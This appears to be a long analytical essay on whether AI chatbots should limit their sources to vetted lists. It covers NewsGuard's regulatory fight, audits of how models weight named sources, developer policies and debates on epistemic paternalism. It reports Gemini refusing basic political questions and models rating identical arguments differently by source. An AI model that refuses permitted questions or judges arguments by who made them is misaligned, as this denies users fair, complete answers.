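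Some of the criteria measure things other than truth. The Free Beacon scores 80. It lost 12.5 points for its handling of opinion, because it doesn't disclose its conservative perspective, and 7.5 for naming its owner on a page that NewsGuard considered hard to find. NewsGuard had also accused it of occasionally publishing falsehoods, citing one example. When the Free Beacon challenged the example, NewsGuard agreed to remove it but didn't admit a factual error.

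In November 2024 two American regulators turned this criticism into a threat. Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel". The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports that he wrote to Microsoft, Apple, Meta and Alphabet demanding information about their work with NewsGuard. Andrew Ferguson, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, alleged that NewsGuard had led advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman in January 2025, and in May the agency demanded NewsGuard's records back to 2018.

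The FTC then attached a condition to the merger of Omnicom and Interpublic, two large advertising groups. The draft it published in June 2025 would have stopped the merged company from using lists based on political or ideological viewpoints to place advertisements. Newsmax filed a 14-page objection. According to NewsGuard's complaint, as quoted in Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard*, Newsmax protested that the draft still let Omnicom use "left-wing NewsGuard".

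The final version, the FTC's *Decision and Order* of September 2025, also rules out lists based on views about the "veracity of news reporting" or on journalistic standards set by a third party. It covers inclusion lists, the advertising equivalent of allowlists, and runs for ten years. Individual advertisers can still ask for such a list. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* argues that the added wording effectively forbids Omnicom from hiring NewsGuard. So one rated outlet lobbied a regulator, which then restricted the use of the ratings. The public could follow this because the FTC published both drafts and NewsGuard sued.

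NewsGuard argues that the government is punishing it for its opinions. Ferguson replied in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (March 2026) that the FTC was investigating possible collusion among advertisers, that 17 such demands were still outstanding, and that NewsGuard had not changed anything it published as a result. The number of demands is weaker evidence than he suggests, because another recipient, the campaign group Media Matters, won an injunction against the FTC's investigation. A federal appeals court upheld the injunction in October 2025 (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2025).

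In April 2026 the FTC settled with three more advertising groups on similar terms and dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records, saying it no longer needed them. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that a judge then declined to block the Omnicom condition while the lawsuit continues, because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm. Appeal judges heard the case on 6 October 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that they pressed NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the company had suffered.

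The FTC's orders cover advertising and don't mention chatbots, but NewsGuard has sold its data to both industries. It is hard to establish how far the ratings affect chatbots. NewsGuard's *Microsoft’s Copilot* (2024) states that a partnership allowed its ratings to be used in Microsoft's chatbot and to "inform its output". Skibinski has since told the Free Beacon that AI companies don't license NewsGuard's ratings of American sites and have used only its data on Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. Microsoft told the Free Beacon that it doesn't train models on NewsGuard data, which leaves open whether Copilot has used the ratings when searching. A Copilot user could not tell from these statements whose judgement had shaped an answer.

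The dispute has also divided advocates of free expression. Gene Hamilton, president of the conservative group America First Legal, objects to the list itself and asks, "Who decides what's reliable and what's not?" The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, which represents NewsGuard in court, regards the ratings as a private company's speech and thinks the threat comes from officials who can punish a company for its opinions. Both positions can be right, because a private list can have too much influence over what people read, and a government that suppresses the list gains even more influence.

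### Open systems rank sources too

Supporters of vetted lists reply that editorial power exists even without a list. NewsGuard's founders hold that neither governments nor "unknown and unaccountable algorithms" should decide what news people consume. A chatbot that can search the whole web still reads only a few pages for each question, and software picks them. In NPR's test, ChatGPT cited the fake local newspapers and Gemini didn't, which amounted to opposite editorial decisions made without a list.

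Rankings can also be harder to challenge than lists. The Free Beacon could read its rating, dispute the evidence and get a passage removed. A publisher whose site appears on the tenth page of search results may never learn why. However, only published lists have this advantage.

AI systems without a vetted list also face political pressure. In July 2025 the Missouri Attorney General (2025) wrote to Microsoft's chief executive to complain about Copilot. A free-speech group had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, and Copilot was one of three that put Trump last. Musk also had Grok's answer about Western civilisation changed overnight.

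The reply therefore refutes the claim that an open system has no editor, but it doesn't show that a list is harmless, because excluding a page is more severe than ranking it low. A low-ranked page can still turn up when a question is specific enough or the user asks for it by name. A chatbot with an English-language allowlist could never have found the Turkish rebuttal Caulfield described, however the user phrased the question.

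The danger also grows with the number of systems that share a list. The FTC made a similar argument in April 2026, when it accused the largest American advertising agencies of agreeing on a common "Brand Safety Floor". A website that fell below the floor risked losing advertising from all of them, whereas agencies competing on their own standards would have offered advertisers a choice. The agencies settled, so the allegations were never tried, but the same reasoning applies to chatbots. NewsGuard AI costs $6 a month, and a reader who dislikes its list can use ChatGPT instead. If ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all adopted that list, the reader would have few alternatives, and any mistake in it would affect the answers of all three.

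## Proposals between a closed list and the open web

Several arrangements let a chatbot access the whole web but change how it uses or presents doubtful pages. Someone still has to judge the sources, whether that is a ratings company, the model, the reader or, on Wikipedia, anyone who joins the discussion.

### Weighting sources by credibility

Search software already scores pages by how well they match a question. A developer can add a second score for the publisher's credibility, so that a doubtful page has to match the question much better than a trusted one to reach the model. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1 and the software multiplies them. A campaign site that scores 0.9 for relevance and 0.3 for credibility gets 0.27. It ranks below a newspaper report that scores 0.5 for relevance and 0.9 for credibility, which gets 0.45.

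A rater's mistakes do less harm with weighting than with an allowlist, because the model can still receive a page from an underrated site when no other page answers the question. The Turkish rebuttal that Caulfield described could reach the model this way.

A fake newspaper such as the Kalamazoo Beacon could also still appear in an answer, because a low score only hurts a page that has competitors, and a fake newspaper's story about an obscure candidate may have almost none. The developer can set a minimum score, but that turns the system into a less strict allowlist. Readers also can't see how the scores affected an answer. The Icelandic study found that the effect is much weaker when developers, instead of scoring sources, just ask the model to favour certain sites.

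### Should it matter who is speaking?

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) argues that AI models already weight sources themselves, letting a source's name affect how they judge an argument without clear rules about when it should. It cites a result from Germani and Spitale (2025) in which a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when no source was named and 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the Chinese government.

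Loi's own audit consisted of 26 automated conversations, 15 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 11 with GPT-4o, both since superseded. In a typical conversation, another AI model presented the same policy argument seven times. It gave no source the first time, then credited "policy researchers", and then named five politicians, think tanks or public bodies in turn. The model under test rated the argument's strength from 0 to 1 each time. Four of the conversations with Claude produced these ratings:

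| Argument | No source | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany should keep its constitutional limit on borrowing | 0.65 | 0.58 (Friedrich Ebert Foundation) | 0.65 (four sources, including Christian Lindner) |
| Germany should loosen that limit | 0.65 | 0.62 (Saskia Esken) | 0.78 (German Economic Institute) |
| A carbon tax is the most efficient climate policy | 0.75 | 0.65 (Christian Lindner) | 0.82 (German Council of Economic Experts) |
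| The main AI risk for governments is hostile use and national security | 0.65 | 0.35 (Chaos Computer Club) | 0.78 (Federal Office for Information Security) |

The same text about AI risk got less than half as high a rating when it was attributed to a hackers' association as when it was attributed to a federal agency. Claude often objected when a source took an unexpected position, but in at least one case it raised its rating for that reason. The Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to the Social Democrats, usually wants more public spending, so Claude doubted an argument for borrowing limits attributed to it. When Lindner, a former finance minister from the free-market Free Democrats, appeared to support looser limits, Claude raised its rating to 0.75. It reasoned that the economic pressure must be severe to overcome his ideology.

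The audit can't show that the names alone caused these differences. The ratings were usually successive answers in one conversation, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones. GPT-4o's ratings varied much less than Claude's, and eight conversations produced identical ratings for every source. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Loi concluded that models stop attending to sources when they detect a test. His October revision withdraws that explanation because the records don't show why the ratings didn't vary.

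Loi then ran a larger, preregistered study, collecting 2,976 usable ratings from five chat systems and a separate evaluator. OpenAI's Sol rated a national-security argument lower when it was attributed to an anti-war organisation than to a Republican student group. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 rated the case for keeping Germany's borrowing limit lower under the name of the Greens' youth wing than under that of the Young Liberals. However, a comparison involving the far-right party AfD didn't fit a simple rule that models lower their rating whenever an argument departs from its source's political side. The study also had no version without a source, so it can show that an argument was rated higher under one name than another, but not whether either name raised or lowered the rating.

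Loi wants developers to replace these habits with an "epistemic constitution", explicit rules for how a model forms and expresses beliefs. He describes two ways to write one. Under the Platonic option, the model judges an argument by its logic and evidence and ignores who made it. This works for a mathematical proof, which a competent reader can check line by line. But a chatbot has to take much of what it reads on trust, such as a company's account of its own safety tests, so it matters who is speaking and what they stand to gain. A tobacco executive's admission that smoking is dangerous, for example, carries extra weight because it goes against his interests.

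The Liberal option lets the model consider the source, under published rules that people can examine, challenge and change. Loi adapts a test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, under which a rule passes if nobody who wants inquiry to stay cooperative and self-correcting could reasonably reject it. He derives eight principles from this test. The model should show where its claims come from and give its reasons for trusting or doubting a source. It should represent disagreement fairly, express the right degree of confidence and answer challenges with reasons. It should change its approach in response to good reasons but not to mere pressure, and reach the same judgement however someone words the question. It should also give more weight to statements that harm the speaker's own interests, if the speaker really made them and the harm is real.

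The proposal's most practical recommendation is that a model should judge separately whether an argument is good, whether its source is credible on the subject, and whether the source really made it. Claude mixed up these judgements when it doubted that the Friedrich Ebert Foundation would defend borrowing limits and then marked down the argument itself.

An allowlist fits neither option neatly. Loi associates the Platonic option with approved sources and central authority, yet an allowlist judges a page only by its source, before the model has read the argument. The difficulty with the Liberal option is the word "reasonably". NewsGuard and Newsmax would probably each call the other's rules for rating news unreasonable, and Scanlon's test can't settle the dispute without a further judgement about who is right. Loi leaves the task of turning his principles into standards an auditor could check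 to future work.

### Labels, and limits that readers set

A chatbot could instead cite whatever it finds and label each source. A label might name the owner, mark a page as opinion or show a reliability score. This would address a failure that NewsGuard found in its election audit, where chatbots almost never identified partisan sites as partisan. Readers would lose no sources, and those who distrust the labels could ignore them.

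The main risk is that people judge the label instead of the argument. *Label Over Logic* (2026) tested this by pairing 32 news headlines with comments and asking participants whether each comment's reasoning was sound. The researchers told some groups that a human, an AI or both together had written the comments, and gave a control group no label. The labels biased people's judgements more than they biased language models' judgements.

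But labels can influence models too. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) asked people and AI models to choose between human and AI passages imitating a literary style. Without labels, the models chose the AI passage 49.4% of the time, which is about chance. Labels shifted the choices of both people and models towards the passage labelled as human-written. The models' bias was about as large when the label credited "an award-winning AI". Both studies concern human and AI authorship, so they don't show how strongly readers would react to the word "partisan" or a score of 20 out of 100. Models can also defer too much to a source marked as verified, which matters if the verifier was wrong.

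Factual labels seem safer than verdicts. Readers can check "funded by a Republican-aligned group" and decide how much it matters, whereas accepting "unreliable" requires trusting the rater. "Owner unknown" would have been an accurate label for the 37 fake local news sites, and probably enough to make a voter suspicious.

Readers can also set the limits themselves, as they do when they choose documents for Gemini Notebook. A reader might allow only peer-reviewed research on a medical question, or one conservative and one progressive newspaper on a tax proposal. The best argument for this approach is that nobody restricts readers' sources without their consent. Its weakness is that people may choose sources they already agree with. They also need to know which sources are good before they start, and people who know that probably need less help than most.

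Sometimes a developer, rather than the reader, sets the limits. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, allows both users and developers to change the default of presenting an objective view. In one example, a developer tells the model to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where it says other companies' customisation must not leave things out in ways that undermine informed opinion. A user-set limit would therefore need to be visible in the product, or users couldn't tell their own choices from someone else's.

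### Different rules for different questions

Another proposal would limit AI systems to strict source lists on settled questions, where the restriction sacrifices the least accuracy, and let them search widely on the rest. A system would classify each question first. It might consult only health agencies and medical research on how a vaccine works, but search the open web on whether vaccination should be compulsory.

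OpenAI's rules already sort questions in a similar way, though they don't attach a source list to each kind. The model should rely on evidence from reliable sources when asked whether the Earth is flat. If the question is whether euthanasia should be legal, it should usually describe the law, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. But it should say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

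The classification is the weak point, because most real questions, such as whether Iceland should join the EU, combine several kinds of question. Loi's suggestion for mixed cases would help, since the model would divide the question into parts, apply different standards to them and show the reader the division.

Refusing to answer is the crudest version of this approach. Android Authority says Gemini declines basic political questions and gives only general overviews on health and finance. Its writer approved of the caution on health and finance but found the political refusals too restrictive. OpenAI takes the same view in its rules, calling refusal to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda".

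A system could also report the expert consensus together with the serious dissent. It would first look for an assessment of the whole field and state the finding and how firmly experts hold it. It would then search separately for critics who have relevant evidence, and report their objections and the replies to them. This would partly satisfy Mill, because readers would learn why the accepted view survives criticism. It would also avoid the false balance of giving a lone sceptic as much space as a scientific academy.

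But someone has to decide which dissent is serious. OpenAI's guidance is to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". These usually go together, but the guidance is hard to apply when they don't. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, while two Australian researchers had growing evidence that a bacterium caused many of them. The guidance has no rule for which should count for more, and a chatbot that went mainly by acceptance would have mentioned the correct explanation only briefly.

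### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google tell their models

A developer's written policy partly determines whether its model may side with such dissenters against an official body. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude, gives the clearest permission. It asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also tells Claude to disagree with experts when there is good reason to, and calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice".

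Under the same constitution, however, Claude should generally keep unsolicited political opinions to itself and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It should also be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that small nudges could affect society as a whole. So Claude may say that a health agency has overstated the evidence for a treatment, but it shouldn't campaign against the agency. The constitution doesn't specify how much evidence Claude needs before it disagrees, and a model that is confidently wrong about an agency could mislead millions of people.

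This permission would also be less useful under a strict allowlist. If Claude can retrieve pages only from the official body, it may be able to check them only against what it learned in training, which could be out of date.

OpenAI's guidance on objectivity has no general rule about official bodies, but in one of its examples the model must contradict a government. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the model should describe the 1989 massacre and explain that China censors discussion of it. An answer that mentions only the square's cultural importance breaks the rules. The example shows what the model should do when a government hides a well-documented event, but not when a respected scientific agency has misread uncertain evidence.

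These passages come from the October 2025 version, which OpenAI has updated twice since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the December 2025 update mainly added principles for teenage users. The August 2026 update clarified, among other things, how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The company's summaries of the updates don't mention official bodies.

Google puts more weight on authority. In describing its approach to Gemini, it says that people asking for information probably want factual answers "supported by authoritative sources", and that on divisive topics they probably want a balanced account of several views. Neither statement covers cases where the authoritative source is wrong. When Google published its guidelines in 2024, it conceded that it would not always get things right (Axios, *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot*, 2024). It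 still warns that Gemini's answers sometimes reflect limited viewpoints.

Of the three, only Anthropic explicitly tells its model that the evidence can outweigh an official position. But outsiders can't fully check how Claude weighs evidence from different websites. According to the constitution, Anthropic may give Claude separate guidance on weighting search results by reliability, and may use some guidelines in training without publishing them widely. The Media Research Center (2026), a conservative advocacy group, complains that the constitution does little to explain how Claude decides which websites are reliable. An article featured in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* similarly says it is unclear which sources the extra guidelines draw on.

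Users also have no formal way to contest the rules. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, argues in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that Anthropic promises Claude will mean well but gives users no way to object when it doesn't. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the constitution doesn't specify who is in charge of changing it. By Loi's standard, Anthropic has published many of the right principles but hasn't made them properly contestable.

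### Wikipedia's public list

Wikipedia's English edition keeps a contestable list of "perennial sources", meaning publications whose reliability its volunteer editors keep arguing about. A publication normally gets an entry after at least two substantial discussions on a noticeboard for sources, or after one formal "request for comment" there. These requests usually run for about a month. An editor who took no part in the argument then writes up the outcome, and is supposed to weigh the arguments instead of counting votes.

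The main ratings are "generally reliable" and "generally unreliable", with a category in between for sources that editors disagree about or that need extra care. Editors can also "deprecate" a source, which discourages nearly all use of it. Ratings can vary by subject. Fox News, for example, has a worse rating for politics and science than for other news. Each entry links to the discussions behind its rating.

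Wikipedia has no separate appeals body for these ratings. Someone who thinks the write-up misrepresents the discussion can ask other editors to review it, and someone with new evidence can start another discussion. A publisher can make its case like anyone else but has no right to a hearing before the rating takes effect.

The best-known dispute began in January 2017, when a Wikipedia editor proposed prohibiting the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, as a source. Supporters cited poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabricated stories. Opponents said the paper was reliable on some subjects and that singling it out was unfair when other papers were also poor. In February, the editors who closed the discussion ruled that Wikipedia should generally not use the Mail as a reference. They accepted that it might be right on some subjects, but reasoned that a better source should exist in those cases.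 The newspaper called the decision politically motivated. Other editors challenged it in 2018, but a second formal discussion upheld it. Some exceptions remain, including limited use of the paper as a source about itself.

The editors' reasoning works well for an encyclopedia, which can leave a claim out until a better source appears. It works less well for a chatbot, whose user wants an answer now and may ask about something only one newspaper has covered.

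Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who became a prominent critic of the site, called in 2025 for it to abolish its source blacklists, which he considers ideologically one-sided. Defenders of the lists point out that editors have also deprecated left-wing sites, such as Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone, and that anyone can read the arguments and reopen them. The process is open, but its participants are self-selected volunteers, and a month-long argument about sourcing rules doesn't attract a cross-section of the public.

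An AI company could copy Wikipedia's source ratings in an afternoon, but they would be much harder to defend without editors who read each source in context and can argue for an exception. A blocklist would remove the Daily Mail even when someone asks what the Daily Mail has said. Wikipedia's list is also slow by design, because editors usually add a publication only after repeated arguments about it. The Kalamazoo Beacon was five weeks old when ChatGPT cited it, so it would almost certainly have had no rating.

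## Whether evidence may be withheld for the reader's own good

Wikipedia's editors avoid citing the Daily Mail because they want an accurate encyclopedia. A chatbot's maker might exclude the newspaper to keep readers from believing its worst stories. That would be epistemic paternalism, which philosophers have debated since the early 1990s, mostly in relation to juries, patients and students.

### The judge and the jury

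The American philosopher Alvin Goldman began the debate in 1991 with a practice most people accept. Judges keep some evidence from juries, such as hearsay, a defendant's past crimes or testimony about his character. This evidence may be true and relevant, but judges exclude it because jurors tend to give it too much weight and may reach the right verdict more often without it.

Goldman observed that this breaks a plausible rule. If one person controls what evidence another gets about a question, and only the quality of her beliefs matters, he should apparently give her all the relevant evidence he can easily supply. After all, a person reasoning alone ought to use all her evidence. The judge withholds some of it, and seems right to do so. According to Jackson, in *What's Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?*, Goldman found the same pattern outside the courts, for example in health classes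 that don't give drug dealers equal time and in rules against deceptive advertising.

Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) defends the practice at book length in *Epistemic Paternalism*. He argues that people overestimate their own reasoning, so they see why others should accept help with it but not why they themselves should. If he is right, merely offering help won't achieve much, because the people who need it will decline.

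In *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority*, Croce (2018) defines epistemic paternalism as interfering with someone's freedom to inquire as she sees fit, without consulting her, in order to improve what she believes or understands. An attempt that fails is still paternalistic, because the definition concerns its purpose.

Ahlstrom-Vij considers such an act justified if it meets two further conditions. The burden-of-proof condition requires evidence that everyone affected is highly likely to benefit, compared with the alternatives. The alignment condition requires that any moral or practical reasons either favour the interference too or have no bearing on it. He doesn't think better beliefs justify every interference. In an example that Bullock quotes in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, he imagines a government with enough control over schools and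 news media to remove all misleading information from public view. He writes that this might do "epistemic wonders for the citizenry", but that there could be very strong reasons to hesitate about giving a government that much control.

Jackson finds the definition too loose. Suppose someone asks a friend for permission to interfere, hears a firm no, and goes ahead anyway. He has consulted her but is still being paternalistic, so Jackson makes lack of consent the test. Jackson also requires the interference to be intentional and significant, because everyone constantly withholds some evidence from almost everyone else. A doctor can interfere without withholding anything, by pressing unwanted facts on a patient or by changing the patient's mind through the choice of which facts to present first. Jackson admits that her definition still doesn't settle what counts as consent or as a significant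 interference, and both questions matter for source lists.

### Who may interfere, and at what cost

Goldman held that only an expert could justifiably play the judge's part. Croce argues that expertise is neither sufficient nor necessary. In his first example, a leading mathematician finds a student working through a famous solved problem as an exercise and tells him the answer. She knows the mathematics but hasn't considered that he would learn more by finishing the problem himself. In his second example, Emma and Frank are equally experienced recruiters. Emma has noticed that Frank is biased against women, so she hides the applicants' identities before he reads their CVs. She is entitled to do this because she knows how his judgement goes wrong, which has little to do with expertise.

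Croce no longer thinks the trick is justified if Frank already distrusts his colleagues and Emma knows that it will damage his trust in her. An AI company with a hidden source list would face a similar problem. The people it most wants to help probably include many who distrust established media, and if they discovered the list, they could take it as proof that they were right. Croce believes that institutions can meet his standard, but accepts that weighing the reasons gets harder as more people are affected.

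Bullock asks why improving people's beliefs should justify withholding evidence from them. If the reason is that better beliefs make people's lives go better, then epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism, which sometimes favours false beliefs. Scare stories about drugs might keep people away from them, a placebo can relieve a deceived patient's pain, and an inflated opinion of oneself may protect against depression. Someone who withholds evidence for readers' wellbeing therefore has no principled objection to lying to them for the same reason.

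The other answer is that true beliefs are valuable in themselves. Bullock doubts that this value can outweigh what she calls personal sovereignty, a person's claim to make the decisions that mainly affect only herself. She imagines someone secretly playing physics lectures to a sleeper, who wakes up knowing some quantum mechanics. The sleeper could fairly complain, even if he had wanted to learn the subject. She adds that hardly any interference with a competent adult could satisfy the alignment condition, because sovereignty always provides some reason against interfering.

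Croce (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good*, replies that some interference makes people more autonomous. In Croce's example, Sarah grew up in a village where everyone believed conspiracy theories about the CIA, including that it was behind the September 11 attacks. She has asked her friend Mary not to discuss the subject. Mary invites her to dinner and presents evidence against the theories anyway, along with articles about how closed communities keep such beliefs alive. Croce thinks Mary is right to do so, even if Sarah's life becomes harder, because Sarah can now choose how to live knowing more of the facts.

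This defence helps opponents of source lists more than supporters, because Mary gives Sarah more evidence, whereas a list takes evidence away. Croce describes the village as an epistemic bubble, a social structure that leaves out relevant sources, and a one-sided list could create one too. His argument would support a chatbot that showed a conspiracy theorist the official report without being asked, but not one that hid the conspiracy theorist's favourite website.

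### Mustard, Peacock and the insurance fraud

Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, sets autonomy aside and argues that withholding evidence can fail even by the paternalist's own standard. In his example, Wadsworth has killed Green. Mustard has worked this out and wants to convince Peacock, who he thinks is prejudiced against another suspect, Scarlett. Neither Mustard nor Peacock has all the evidence.

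| Fact | Mustard | Peacock |
|---|---|---|
| Wadsworth's fingerprints were on the weapon | Knows | Learns from Mustard |
| Green was about to report Wadsworth's insurance fraud | Knows | Learns from Mustard |
| Wadsworth has no alibi | Knows | Learns from Mustard |
| A witness saw Scarlett leave the mansion that evening | Knows | Never learns |
| Scarlett and Green had a bitter divorce | Knows | Already knows |
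| Scarlett works in the insurance industry | Doesn't know | Already knows |
| Scarlett has gambling debts to pay soon | Doesn't know | Already knows |

Mustard expects Peacock to make too much of the divorce, so he doesn't tell her that Scarlett was at the mansion. His plan works, and Peacock correctly concludes that Wadsworth is the murderer. But if she had known about Scarlett's visit, she would have connected it with the insurance job and the debts, and realised that Scarlett was involved in the fraud. Joshi calls this damage to her beliefs about the fraud an epistemic spillover, by analogy with a factory whose pollution harms people who never bought its products.

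Whether Peacock is better off overall depends on what she would otherwise have believed. If the visit would have convinced her that Scarlett was the killer, Mustard has spared her a serious error but also kept a useful truth from her. If it would only have made her less sure about Wadsworth, he has probably done her more harm than good. In a continuation of the story, Peacock has nothing to tell the police about Scarlett, and they convict an innocent woman, Mrs White, for which Joshi holds Mustard partly responsible.

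Mustard understood his own evidence but went wrong because he didn't know what else Peacock knew. The same fact can support different conclusions for people who know different things, so a good interferer has to understand both the subject and the other person's evidence. Joshi cites research suggesting that this is hard in politics. Partisans tend to overestimate how extreme their opponents' views are, and the most politically active people misjudge them most.

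One objection is that spillovers could also be good, since the withheld evidence might have misled Peacock about something else. Joshi replies that people usually interpret evidence correctly, so withholding it will usually leave them worse informed. That seems right for insurance fraud, but less clearly right for subjects linked by politics. Someone who gives too much weight to a dubious story about a vaccine may do so again when thinking about drug companies or health regulators. Joshi also argues that people who withhold evidence are responsible for the harm this causes even if it also does good, just as an artist who pollutes a lake while painting a beautiful mural is responsible for the pollution.

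Expertise doesn't solve the problem either, because evidence can bear on fields outside an expert's own. In Joshi's simplified example, someone persuades a conservative that climate change is real by emphasising green jobs and exports. The listener now accepts the science but may also believe, wrongly, that cutting emissions involves no economic sacrifice. A climate scientist who wanted to prevent that side effect would have to make judgements about economics, in which she is not an expert.

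### One list for millions of readers

Mustard knew Peacock, but the people who draw up a source list know almost nothing about the individuals who will use it, and they leave out the same sources for everyone. Suppose they leave out the site of a campaign group that exaggerates the cancer risk from a pesticide. Most readers might be better informed as a result. But the site could also hold an accurate record of chemical spills, and a reader who had noticed dead fish in a local river might have connected them to a spill. The people who made the list couldn't have known about the fish. They also blocked a whole site, whereas Mustard withheld one fact.

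A chatbot could learn more about its readers than any committee could, because they reveal a lot in conversation. But using that knowledge to decide which evidence each reader can handle would be more intrusive than a fixed list of sources, and harder for anyone outside the company to check.

Asking the reader what she wants is simpler than withholding evidence for her own good. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, imagines someone in a library who overhears a stranger say she wants to learn about the Vietnam War. He hides the one unreliable book on the shelf before she gets there. This may well help her, but her interests could shift as she reads, towards war photography or the battles her father fought in, and the flawed book might be a good place to start on those. If he asked what she wanted and told her about the book's faults, he could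 help her more without acting paternalistically. A chatbot can also ask what a reader wants and explain a source's faults in a sentence or two.

Joshi doesn't think his argument counts against a judge who withholds evidence from a jury. A jury has one question to answer, a correct verdict matters far more than the jurors' other beliefs, and jurors can read whatever they like after the trial. Simpson also accepts withholding evidence from juries but resists extending the practice to public debate. Unlike a jury, a general-purpose chatbot answers many kinds of questions, and the restriction on its sources has no set end.

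The spillover argument is much weaker against lists that exclude only fabrications. Scarlett did visit the mansion, but the story that Ukraine bombed its own monastery was false. Excluding that story removes no evidence about who attacked the monastery, though it could hamper someone studying Russian propaganda. Vetters who reject sites for being partisan or for mixing opinion with news will exclude many more true facts and so cause more spillovers.

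A defender of lists could also reply that a policy can help most people even if its makers don't know their circumstances, as speed limits do. Joshi allows for this, since he claims only that the risk of spillovers is a reason against withholding evidence, which other reasons can outweigh. But Ahlstrom-Vij's burden-of-proof condition requires evidence that everyone affected is highly likely to benefit, and a single list for millions of people could hardly meet it.

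There are also ways to correct for misleading evidence without hiding it. Joshi discusses one that the philosopher Endre Begby calls evidential preemption, in which an expert tells people that researchers have already taken a piece of evidence into account. A chatbot could show a climate sceptic's temperature chart and explain how scientists had accounted for it. The reader could still use the chart on other questions. This works only if scientists have in fact accounted for the chart and the reader believes the chatbot.

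### When a source list interferes with inquiry

Anyone using a restricted chatbot can also use a search engine, so the restriction may not interfere with their inquiry at all. GOV.UK Chat seems not to interfere, since users wouldn't expect it to survey critics of government policy. Similarly, a museum guide doesn't interfere with visitors' inquiry by answering from the museum's records.

A chatbot that people use to search the whole web is a harder case. Joshi suggests that people who summarise evidence can leave some of it out without being paternalistic, if the summary is representative and the rest remains reasonably accessible. But he admits there are grey areas, such as a report that includes an awkward finding but buries it in footnote 38.

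By this standard, it matters a great deal whether the chatbot discloses its own limits. If it reports the main objections and mentions that it hasn't consulted the critics' own sites, readers are free to keep looking, but they have no reason to if the answer reads like a complete survey when it isn't one. Refusing to open a page the reader has asked for by name is the clearest interference, though the reader can usually still open it in a browser.

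Ranking is easier to defend than exclusion. Jackson compares it to arranging food in a canteen, an example from the literature on "nudges", which change how options are presented without removing any. Some food has to be at eye level, so the canteen may as well put the healthy food there. Information also has to come in some order, and she thinks choosing the order that helps people understand may be one of the rare cases in which epistemic paternalism is uncontroversially justified. The same argument favours weighting sources by credibility rather than using an allowlist, except where a low rank keeps a page from reaching the model at all.

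### Disclosure, opt-outs and consent

People can consent to restricted evidence. Bernal and Axtell (2020), in the essay collection *Epistemic Paternalism*, point out that scientists who run blinded experiments and citizens who agree to serve on a jury accept rules that keep information from them. Subscribers to NewsGuard AI similarly choose to pay for its restricted sources. Readers who choose their own documents consent even more clearly.

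Disclosure alone is weaker, because it tells people about a restriction without asking whether they want it. It does prevent a kind of case that Bernal and Axtell describe as particularly disputed, in which people don't know that anyone is interfering, who it is or why. But a vague notice may not cover what the company later does. Accepting a promise to avoid misinformation doesn't mean agreeing to the line in Grok's prompt about Elon Musk and Donald Trump. Jackson leaves open exactly what a person has to consent to. For source lists, a reasonable answer would include the criteria and who can change them.

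Courts also usually let the lawyers on both sides see evidence that is kept from the jury, and the lawyers can argue about it before the judge and later on appeal. A disclosure notice doesn't provide this protection, because nobody argues for the pages on a chatbot's hidden blocklist.

An opt-out goes further, because readers who object to a chatbot's default list of vetted sources can switch it off at once. Readers who leave the list on have arguably consented, but only if they noticed the switch, so it has to be prominent rather than three menus deep.

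An opt-out, however, may lose the people the list was supposed to help. Ahlstrom-Vij's case for paternalism rests on overconfidence, and overconfident readers are the ones most likely to decide they don't need the list. If he is right, a company has to choose between respecting their decision and protecting them from it. Bullock would respect the decision, but other philosophers would not always do so. Bernal and Axtell summarise a chapter in their collection by Clinton Castro, Adam Pham and Alan Rubel, who accept that Facebook's measures against false news and epistemic bubbles were paternalistic but argue that they were permissible. They think many such policies should be a permanent part of the internet.

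### Protecting other people, or the provider

A restriction isn't paternalistic if its purpose is to protect someone else. Pritchard (2013) gives the example of seat-belt laws, which are paternalistic if they exist to protect the wearer, but not if they exist to stop unbelted passengers in the back from injuring the people in front. Croce makes a similar concession about biased recruiters. It may be wrong to hide applicants' names for the recruiter's own good, but right to hide them because the applicants deserve a fair assessment.

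Many contested questions involve decisions that affect other people. A parent who believes a false story about the measles vaccine puts other people's children at risk, and voters help choose a government for everybody. Bullock's objection has little force here, because personal sovereignty covers decisions that mainly affect the person who makes them. The company must instead show that the false belief would cause serious harm, that hiding the source would reduce that harm, and that a warning wouldn't work nearly as well.

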